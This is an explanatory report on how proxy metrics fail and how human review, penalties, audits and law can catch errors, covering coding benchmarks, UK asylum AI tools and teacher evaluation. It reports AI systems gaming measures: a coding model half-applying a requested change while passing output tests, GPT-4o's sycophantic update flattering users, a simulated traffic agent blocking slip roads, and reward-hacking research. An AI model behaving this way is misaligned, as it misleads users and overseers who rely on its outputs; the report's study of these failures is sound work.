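One task was to print all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, so the code would have passed a test of its output. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, long warnings would be split between two places. A maintainer would notice this because maintainers have to work with the code afterwards.

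Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in October 2026. These are weighted scores on difficult tasks, not merge rates, so they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. They suggest that good models still miss requirements that maintainers leave unstated. A rubric like this is also a proxy, though a better one than tests alone. If developers train models to score well on it, maintainers will have to read new patches to find out whether it still reflects their judgement.

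### Faults in the tests, and in the reviews

Careful reading can also uncover faults in the measure itself. OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that it had stopped using the benchmark because some tests were flawed and some of the material had leaked into models' training data. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

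OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Five software engineers read each task that an automatic filter had flagged, and 249 of the 731 were judged broken. A separate review that relied mostly on AI agents found 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests rejected good solutions because they demanded details that nobody had asked for, while others accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers found tests that accepted incomplete solutions more than twice as often as the agents did.

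If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be legitimate solutions to badly described tasks, but lucky guesses and incomplete repairs would count the same toward the score.

Maintainers also miss problems when they review code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged. When the researchers timed the programs, they found that nine of the patches had brought no significant improvement or had slowed the program down. Reading code is a poor way to judge its speed, and timing the programs before merging would have shown the problem.

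Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged AI patches and 5,044 merged human patches from the same projects. The AI patches had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If, hypothetically, 10% of the human patches needed one, about 15% of the AI patches would. AI and human patches may involve different kinds of work, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Still, a merge is only a proxy for good code, which weakens any claim that METR's maintainers supplied the true score.

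### The asylum pilots

The Home Office also applied both kinds of evaluation to its asylum tools. Staff logs showed savings of 23 and 37 minutes per case. Reviewers who re-read a sample of decisions found no clear change in quality and attributed none of the faulty decisions to the summary tool.

How reassuring this is depends on how large a rise in errors the reviewers could have detected. The usual formula for comparing two error rates is

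n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of decisions to check in each group, p₁ is the error rate without the tool, and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of 5% significance and an 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives the earlier figure of about 1,060 decisions in each group.

Even if reviewers had re-read all 334 cases logged with the summary tool and all 95 logged without it, they would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting that rise. For an 80% chance, the error rate would have had to triple, from 5% to about 15%, or reach about 12% in the search pilot, which had 270 and 214 cases. The reviewers read only a sample, so their chances were lower still. The finding rules out a disastrous rise in errors, but not one that would harm dozens of people in every thousand.

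Specialists had also removed the faulty 9% of summaries beforehand, so the pilot tested the software together with expert checking. An office that drops the checking is using a system the pilot did not test.

Staff reported problems that the time logs could not record. Of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase, 26 answered a survey. Only 42% of respondents thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and about six people (23%) were not fully confident in their content. Some interviewees complained that the summaries didn't indicate where in the transcript each point came from, which makes errors slow to find. The interviewees also said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. This is weaker evidence, because people often can't tell what has influenced them and few readily admit to relying on a shortcut.

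### The tools in daily use

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. A week before the second release, a minister defended the evaluation in a written answer to Parliament. The answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), repeated the pilot's figures and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation's methods. But the pilot's sample was small, and good methods do not make up for that.

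In a second answer, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a claim before deciding it. He also described regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and an inbox where staff can report errors in the search tool. He said similar arrangements would follow for summaries.

Critics have since obtained some of the department's own checks. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by a digital-rights campaign in October 2026, reports that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate in those was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed.

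If the experts picked those summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. They may have picked them for another reason, or marked them more strictly than the pilot's specialists did. But if both of the critics' figures are typical, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries would fail a check, and experts would look at three of the 1,000.

A caseworker who reads the whole transcript can notice an error in the summary before it leads to a wrong decision. But much of the 23-minute saving presumably comes from reading less of the transcript, so the department will struggle to keep the full saving while relying on a full reading to catch mistakes.

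Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's text against its source. They also object that claimants don't learn that AI summarised their interview and can't see or correct the summary. Yet the claimant is the person most likely to notice that a summary has left out an arrest or confused two dates. Alsherif and Deen want the government to suspend both tools and publish its assessments of them.

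The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and that it will publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the immigration inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. Nobody has yet published a comparison large enough to show whether the tools make decisions better or worse.

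### An update that users liked

The review in the asylum pilots was too small to settle much. At OpenAI, by contrast, testers noticed something wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway on 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. It also encouraged impulsive decisions and fed users' anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

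In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had released the update. Automatic evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

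Part of the cause was that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the training had just pushed the model towards answers that users like. A check that uses the same proxy as the training will tend to miss the distortions the training causes.

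Nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so we can't conclude from this episode that companies should always trust their testers. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault, and that testers are uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would raise concerns about 40 faulty updates and 190 sound ones, so only 17% of their concerns would be justified. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could get used to overruling its testers and usually be right to do so.

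Even a 17% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to wait a few days when hundreds of millions of people use the product. Testers could use that time to work out what bothers them, and someone could then write a test for it. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch on qualitative grounds even when A/B results look good.

### How managers read a scorecard

Companies have tried for decades to keep one kind of number from dominating their decisions. A balanced scorecard puts financial results beside measures of customers, internal processes, and staff learning, and a manager then forms an overall judgement. In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio tested how people use one.

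In one experiment, 58 MBA students played a senior executive at a clothing company and rated the managers of two divisions. One division sold clothes to teenagers, and the other sold uniforms to businesses. Each division's scorecard had 16 measures. Eight were common to both divisions, and eight were unique to that division and reflected its strategy.

Lipe and Salterio made four versions of the materials, independently varying which division the common measures favoured and which the unique measures favoured. If students had used the whole scorecard, both kinds of measure would have affected their ratings, but only the common measures had a significant effect. The students largely ignored the unique measures, which made up half of the scorecard and were designed around each division's own goals.

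A likely reason is that people can compare two divisions' sales growth at a glance, but must judge a measure that only one division has by itself. The participants were students with nothing at stake. But Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in another paper called *The Balanced Scorecard*, found that people used the unique measures more when they had to justify their ratings to a superior, or when an independent report confirmed the quality of the measures.

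Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004) tried a simpler change in *Debiasing Balanced Scorecard Evaluations*. Participants rated performance on each of the 16 measures separately, and a fixed rule then combined the ratings. With this change, both kinds of measure affected the result. Research on prediction also favours having people make the individual ratings and a rule combine them.

### A bank that gave supervisors discretion

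The same tendency appeared in a real company with money at stake. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, studied a large financial services firm that had set its branch managers' bonuses by formula. The firm switched to a scorecard covering six areas, including finance, customers and staff, and supervisors decided each quarter how to weight each measure.

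A comparison of the ratings and bonuses with the measures showed that supervisors gave most of the weight to financial results, which the firm had hoped to avoid. They ignored some measures that predicted a branch's future financial performance, gave weight to others that predicted nothing useful, and changed their criteria from one quarter to the next. They also considered factors that were not on the scorecard.

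Discretion can be valuable if a supervisor knows something the measures leave out, such as a burst pipe that closed a branch for a month. But supervisors also failed to use predictive measures, so such knowledge is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Many branch managers complained of favouritism and said they couldn't tell what the firm was rewarding. The firm had added judgement badly, and it eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based only on revenue, which was narrower than the measure it had tried to improve on. This was only one firm, however, and a scorecard with fixed weights might have lasted longer.

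### Weighing test scores against classroom observation

The largest attempt to work out such weights was the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded from 2009. About 3,000 teachers in six US school districts volunteered. Researchers measured how much each teacher's pupils' test scores rose after allowing for earlier scores, surveyed the pupils about their lessons, and had trained observers score videos of the teachers at work.

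*Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (Gates Foundation, 2013) compared four ways of combining the three measures. The table gives the results for middle school English. The correlations are between a teacher's combined score and their underlying effect on each kind of test. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how steady a teacher's combined score would be from one year or class to another.

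| Weights (test gains / pupil survey / observation) | Correlation with gains on state tests | Correlation with gains on harder tests | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% / 17% / 2% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Observation counts for almost nothing in the first set of weights, which the researchers chose to predict gains on the state test as well as possible. This is to be expected, since past gains on a test are the best guide to future gains on the same test. But it is a poor reason to dismiss observation, because people add qualitative review to notice what the test score doesn't measure. Weighting a review by how well it predicts the score penalises it for noticing those things.

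The third column is a fairer comparison, because the harder tests asked pupils to explain their reasoning and write short answers. The weights that best predicted the state test were the worst at predicting these tests, though the differences are small and no combination predicted them well. Giving test gains 33% or 50% of the weight also produced much steadier scores, and the project recommended staying within that range.

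To check whether teachers scored well only because they had good pupils, the researchers then assigned classes to teachers at random. Groups of teachers with higher scores went on to produce larger gains, by about the amount predicted. The researchers had to adjust for the many pupils who moved out of their assigned classes, more than half in some districts. The experiment also measured success mainly by tests. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Rothstein and Mathis, 2013) argued that the project had not shown which weights a school should use, since its measures captured different aspects of teaching and the right balance depends on what a school values. That objection is sound, and it applies to any office that hopes to decide from data alone how much accuracy is worth compared with speed.

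### When the observers are biased

The project's observers were far from perfectly reliable. Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, had 129 school leaders and teachers score videos of 67 teachers. One lesson scored by one school leader had a reliability of about 0.51. Adding a second lesson raised it to 0.58 if the same person scored it and to 0.67 if a different person did.

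By the standard formula, if two scores have independent errors and each has reliability r, their average has reliability 2r / (1 + r). When r is 0.51, this gives 0.675, almost exactly the result with two observers. Having the same observer score a second lesson helps less because much of the error comes from the observer and is repeated. An office with time for two reviews of a caseworker should therefore assign them to different reviewers. School leaders scored their own teachers slightly higher than outsiders did but ranked them in much the same order.

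A second observer does not help if both share the same bias. Campbell and Ronfeldt (2018), in *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*, reanalysed the project's data and found lower ratings for men and for teachers whose classes had many Black, Hispanic, male or low-scoring pupils. Data from the randomly assigned classes indicated that worse teaching was unlikely to explain the lower ratings. A district that added observation to make its evaluations fairer could have penalised teachers for the pupils they taught.

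Schools have also used combined ratings to guide teachers' training, pay and dismissal. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher et al., 2018) evaluated one such programme, which used observations and test gains in three districts and four charter school networks. Pupils' results were no better overall than at similar schools elsewhere. The schools rated very few teachers as poor, so the ratings seldom led to much change. A better measure of teaching may have had little effect because the people responsible hardly acted on it.

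### Weights and vetoes

Fixed weights would have prevented most of the problems at the bank, where supervisors could return to relying on the financial figures every quarter. They suit faults that vary in severity, such as a decision letter that is harder to follow than it should be. But a weighted average also allows a high score on one measure to offset a serious fault. In Zeng and colleagues' formula, for example, shorter reasoning made up for less safe answers.

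Suppose one version of a claims tool scores 95 out of 100 on speed and automatic tests but 40 with the people who read its decisions, because it sometimes invents evidence. Another version scores 65 on both. If the two scores are weighted equally, the version that invents evidence wins by 67.5 to 65. FrontierCode avoids this by giving zero to any patch with a fault that would block a merge, however good the rest is.

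A veto is risky because it gives one reviewer the kind of power that hiring managers had when they overruled a test and got worse results. An office can limit that risk by having reviewers record their findings before they see the numbers, and by allowing a veto only for a specific fault that a second reader confirms. GPT-4o's testers could not have met that standard because they had only a feeling that something was off. Such a concern justifies delaying a decision to read more cases, but it is a weak reason to reject the work outright.

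## Which safeguards work, and at what cost?

A reviewer's veto comes after a measure has already shaped months of work. An office can also act earlier, when it chooses the measure or decides how strongly to optimize for it. Every safeguard takes staff time or reduces the gain that made the measure attractive.

### Choosing the measure

Before an office relies on a proxy, it can review a sample of finished cases to check whether those with better scores were decided better. The sample should include some of the highest-scoring cases, because large errors are concentrated there.

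Testing a new tool takes fewer claims if two caseworkers decide each claim, one with the tool and one without. When the only options are to approve or refuse, two matching decisions are both right or both wrong, so a reviewer only has to read the claims the caseworkers disagree on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool turns 4% of decisions from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. About 430 claims would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise in errors, while a test with two separate groups would need roughly 1,060 claims in each. A reviewer would need to read only about 22 of the 430, but deciding 430 claims a second time at 60 minutes each would take 430 hours. Caseworkers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the tool, which would raise the number of claims needed.

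The office has to repeat the test once the proxy becomes a target. England's recorded ambulance response times probably became less reliable after managers' jobs began to depend on them, and no earlier test could have revealed that.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends working out why a measure correlates with the goal before attaching rewards to the measure. For example, a teacher might notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and start giving marks for questions. Pupils would then ask questions that waste the class's time. Manheim also suggests that designers imagine how people could game a measure before they use it. This takes little effort, but it can tempt designers to close every loophole with a rule about method, which takes away discretion that good staff use well.

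Using several measures makes gaming harder when raising one tends to lower another, but it does little when the same trick raises them all. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, doesn't help if teachers alter the answer sheets. Each new measure also has its own loopholes, and staff may lose track of what matters.

Merging measures or groups of cases into one figure can hide which office or system performs better. In an invented example, office A gets 96% of simple claims and 80% of hard ones right, while office B gets 94% and 75%. If half of A's claims are hard but only a tenth of B's are, A's overall accuracy is 88% and B's is 92%, so A looks worse even though it is more accurate on both kinds of claim.

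An office can also use some measures without tying rewards to them. Chicago's retests worked as a check because teachers could not prepare answers for them. Such a measure is hard to keep separate from rewards. Manheim describes a British reading test that researchers found useful for identifying children at risk of falling behind. Officials soon used it to grade teachers and schools.

### Stopping early and capping rewards

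The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point worked much like early stopping. The penalty also left a larger gap between proxy and true scores, so the researchers dropped it from their other experiments. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Stopping at the right time requires a separate check on the goal, because the proxy score doesn't show when the true score starts to fall.

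A cap rewards people only up to a set standard. Salespeople with a capped bonus have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers. However, a cap can become a target. Manheim cites airlines, which began to schedule crews close to the legal limit on working hours once they had to measure those hours. A cap also removes the reason to do better, and a sharp threshold encourages falsification like that behind the spike in ambulance times at eight minutes.

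### Staying close to a trusted baseline

A third kind of limit penalises a program for departing from a way of working that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show in *Correlated Proxies* that this guarantees an improvement as long as the proxy correlates with the true goal in the situations that arise under that way of working.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. A program that maximised average speed learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues define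 reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that gives a worse true result than the baseline.

The guarantee measures departure with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This squares the change in each situation-action combination's share, divides it by the old share, and adds up the results. If an office raises quick approvals from 10% to 20% of its decisions, the divergence is 0.1²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9, or about 0.11. Raising them from 1% to 11% gives about 1.01, because the same shift counts for more when the action used to be rare.

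Let p be the rise in the average proxy score and t the rise in the average value of the goal, both in standard deviations under the baseline. Let r be the correlation between the two. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the goal and a part unrelated to it:

proxy = r × goal + √(1 − r²) × unrelated part

A new way of working can raise the average of the unrelated part by at most √χ². Any proxy gain beyond what that could explain must come from the goal, which gives

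t ≥ (p − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and invented values for the rest.

| Departure from baseline (√χ²) | Proxy gain (p) | Guaranteed gain in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.125 |
| 2.0 | 1.10 | None (−0.125) |

The last row has the best proxy value, but the guarantee no longer holds there. A negative figure means that the formula can't rule out harm from the change, not that the change did harm.

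The guarantee holds only if the new process does nothing the baseline never did, because otherwise the correlation gives no information about the result. The right-hand side of the formula must also be above zero, which someone has to check with real figures. To estimate r, the office must measure the goal in enough reviewed cases. An estimate of 0.8 from 200 cases is compatible with a true value of about 0.74, which would cut the guarantee in the second row to about 0.04. The formula guarantees only an average improvement over the baseline. It doesn't protect any particular group of claimants, and an improvement on a poor baseline may have little value.

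Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticised the earlier method's protection in the worst case as weak. They train a program to do as well as possible under the least favourable goal that fits the known correlation. Their bound is

t ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

For the first row of the table, the newer bound guarantees 0.14 instead of 0.125. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, so the newer one gives a stronger guarantee but doesn't widen the range of changes an office can know to be safe. In five simulated settings, the new method gave better worst-case results. A version that assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features also lets people see which features would do the most damage if they were wrong in the proxy.

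### Rare errors and the choice of penalty

The correlation is the hardest condition to check, because very rare errors can greatly reduce it. In a hypothetical example, a program's score equals each answer's true value, which has a standard deviation of 1, except that one answer in a million gets 10,000 extra points by mistake. The correlation is then only about 0.1, yet a reviewer who checks 200 answers will almost certainly find that every score matches the true value.

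A program could raise its average score by 10 points by giving the faulty answer once in every 1,000 attempts. Developers usually base the penalty in language-model training on the KL divergence, which would be about 0.006 in this case, a hundredth of its value for choosing the best of four answers. The χ² divergence would be about 1, so a penalty based on it would count this trick much more heavily, though a developer who believed the correlation was nearly perfect would still set the penalty too low.

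Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors have heavy tails, a program can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score under a KL penalty with no real improvement over the baseline. Capping the score of each answer prevents this. If no answer could earn more than 10 points, the trick in the example would add only about 0.01 points to the average. Capping only the average leaves the problem in place.

### What the penalty achieved in simulations

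Laidlaw and colleagues compared two penalties. One limits how far a program's actions depart from the baseline in each situation, and the other also limits how far the situations it brings about depart from the baseline. The difference matters for a simulated insulin pump whose proxy includes the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

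The table gives true results in each simulation's own units, and figures closer to zero are better. In the pandemic simulation, the program sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
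| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in all three cases. The broader penalty prevented this and achieved about 85% of the possible improvement for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for the pandemic. The safeguard's main drawback is that a program kept close to current practice can't find a much better practice.

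These results also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each one. Researchers can find that strength in a simulation, where they can see the true result, but an office usually can't. For a language model, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the standard KL penalty, with a true score of 16.94 compared with 16.81. The baseline scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16.

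### Making gaming harder

People can't easily game a measure they don't know. Manheim discusses several ways to keep them uncertain, relying more on reasoning and examples than on experiments.

A secret measure works best when people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing how they will be scored. Staff tend to work out the measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so an office has to change it regularly, just as examiners write new questions each year. Even then, people who know what sort of question usually comes up have an unfair advantage.

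An office can also publish its measures but set their weights at random, or choose the weights after the work is finished. A caseworker who doesn't know whether speed or accuracy will count has a reason to attend to both, particularly if they dislike risk. But random weights reward some people for luck, and choosing weights afterwards delays feedback and lets managers favour their friends. To counter favouritism, Manheim suggests fixing the method of random choice in advance and making the draw at the end.

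Random audits preserve more openness. An office can publish its standards and announce that it will re-read one claim in 20, keeping secret only which ones. If a caseworker has falsified 20 files, a 5% audit has a 64% chance of including at least one. With five falsified files, the chance is only 23%, so audits are better at catching habitual gaming than occasional cheating. As with Medicare's payments, the penalty must also exceed what people gain from the cases nobody catches. For an office with 1,000 claims, the audit would take about 50 hours if each re-read takes an hour.

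Public bodies should be especially reluctant to hide the rules they use to decide claims. Hiding the rules may stop applicants from learning which phrases raise a score, but it also stops an honest applicant from showing that the office applied the wrong rule. Hiding the timing of an audit doesn't prevent applicants from showing this.

### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Human review helps only if reviewers notice mistakes, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, can keep them from doing so. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to point out an event that both groups' instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

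Experts are vulnerable to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be, so the experiment measures how people respond to errors, not how often errors would occur in a clinic.

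Giving people more time to decide can help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues found that people who had longer were less likely to follow an AI's wrong predictions about students' performance. This is a problem for an office that introduces a tool to save time and then relies on hurried staff to correct its errors.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the computer's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think*, including one that asked people for their own decision first. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. They also take some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

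An office with limited reviewing time has to choose between checking every case briefly and reviewing a few carefully. Suppose it has 50 hours for 1,000 claims, 80 of them wrong. It could spend three minutes on each claim or an hour on each of 50. If a brief check catches 5% of errors and a careful review catches 90%, the brief checks would find about four errors and the careful reviews about 3.6. These detection rates are invented, but they show that a few careful reviews can catch nearly as many errors as a brief check of every claim. The careful reviews also let the office roughly estimate the error rate and learn why the errors occurred.

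### Reasons that look good

Requiring written reasons gives reviewers and claimants something to check, but software can produce reasons that meet the requirement without being useful. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) tested a language model on 300 invented banking cases. Its written instructions were to explain its decisions, including any decision to defer a case until someone had more information. In 27% of deferrals the model gave no useful explanation, for instance only a statement that a complex case needed further review.

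The researchers then added fixed rules outside the model that decided about a third of the cases and filled in standard reasons. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7%. The drop came entirely from the standard reasons, which scored perfectly because the researchers had written them to include everything the test required. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote were empty, but there were too few to conclude that the model had got worse.

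The same experiment shows why an office can't judge decisions by how well it explains them. When the researchers removed information from the case files, the rule-based system gave its best explanations while getting only 39% of decisions right. Fixed rules are useful for clear cases, such as a file with almost no documents, and they leave a record that an auditor can follow, but they cannot supply information that nobody collected.

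### Appeals that nobody brings

A series of successful appeals can expose a faulty rule. A low rate of successful appeals is poor evidence of quality, however, because it depends on three things:

successful appeals per decision = error rate × share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

In a hypothetical example, office A gets 5% of its decisions wrong, 40% of the people affected by those errors appeal, and 75% of them win, so 1.5% of all its decisions are overturned. Office B gets 15% wrong, but its letters are confusing and only 10% of the people affected appeal. With the same success rate, 1.1% of its decisions are overturned. Office B has the lower overturn rate even though it makes mistakes three times as often.

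Comparisons between countries leave a similar uncertainty. Niu (2026) found in *The Chancellor Trap* that publicly recorded AI failures were less common in countries with more capable and more digital governments, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Such governments may make fewer mistakes, or they may deal with mistakes internally before the public hears of them, and the records don't show which.

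Niu focuses more on who controls the information that reaches a decision-maker, and compares the problem to one in China's Tang dynasty. Emperors who wanted faster military orders used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems seemed urgent. A program that summarises a claimant's interview can have a similar influence, even when a caseworker still signs every decision. Niu proposes "auditable friction", a safeguard that nobody has yet tested. It would add points where people must stop and check, and record what evidence the system showed them and what it left out.

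An office can directly estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong by sending a random sample of them to the appeal body. The estimate would not depend on claimants' willingness to appeal. The appeal body would need more staff, and the office would have to correct any mistakes found.

### Giving someone power to stop

Reviewers have little effect if their manager's bonus depends on speed. The best evidence for making reviewers independent comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

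Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The results also may not apply to disability claims, because judging a claim leaves more room for honest disagreement than measuring pollution.

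*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) argues that safety tests come under the same competitive pressures as the products they assess. It recommends overseeing AI through continuing inquiry rather than fixed tests. That is sensible when developers can train a model towards a known test, but an inquiry also needs people who can act on what they find. At OpenAI, testers noticed something was wrong with the GPT-4o update but could not stop its release.

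An assessor who has the power to stop releases, and who is blamed for bad ones but never for delays, will tend to stop too many, and claimants will wait longer. The office can limit this by setting the grounds for a pause in advance and requiring a decision within a few days.

### What the law requires

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If it allows such a decision based on a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

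The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

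These oversight duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, changed the timetable. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply to uses such as recruitment and public benefits from December 2, 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

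The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. This right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation.

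Telling people about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes. The experiments on time pressure support that criticism, because suppliers don't decide how much time caseworkers get.

The UK relaxed its version of the GDPR rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, effective from February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, but they must tell those people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive information such as health records. These duties apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so the Home Office's asylum tools probably fall outside them as long as caseworkers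 really examine the claims.

The United States has no general federal law requiring human review of automated decisions. The Constitution's guarantee of due process gives people some protection against the government. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 ruling in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to provide human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact uses of AI, but it allowed waivers. Some states have narrower laws. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a licensed clinician makes the decision.

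### A procedure for the office with 1,000 claims

The claims office in the earlier invented example could combine these safeguards as follows. "Tested" means researchers have tried something similar and measured the result, though not necessarily in a claims office. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what a good decision is and which faults are serious enough to stop the tool. | Only proposed |
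| 2. Ask staff and claimants' representatives how someone could cut minutes per case without helping claimants. | Only proposed |
| 3. Have different caseworkers decide about 430 claims with and without the tool, and review the disagreements. | Supported by theory |
| 4. Use minutes per case for planning, and keep it out of staff bonuses and the supplier's fee. | Supported by theory |
| 5. In difficult claims, have caseworkers record a provisional view before they see the tool's output. | Tested |
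| 6. Re-read a random 5% of finished claims, including refusals that nobody appealed. | Supported by theory |
| 7. Assign reviewers at random, pay them a fixed amount, and have someone else repeat some of their checks. | Tested |
| 8. Let a person with no speed target pause the tool when a second reader confirms a serious fault. | Only proposed |
| 9. Repeat step 3 whenever the tool changes or someone attaches a reward to its results. | Supported by theory |

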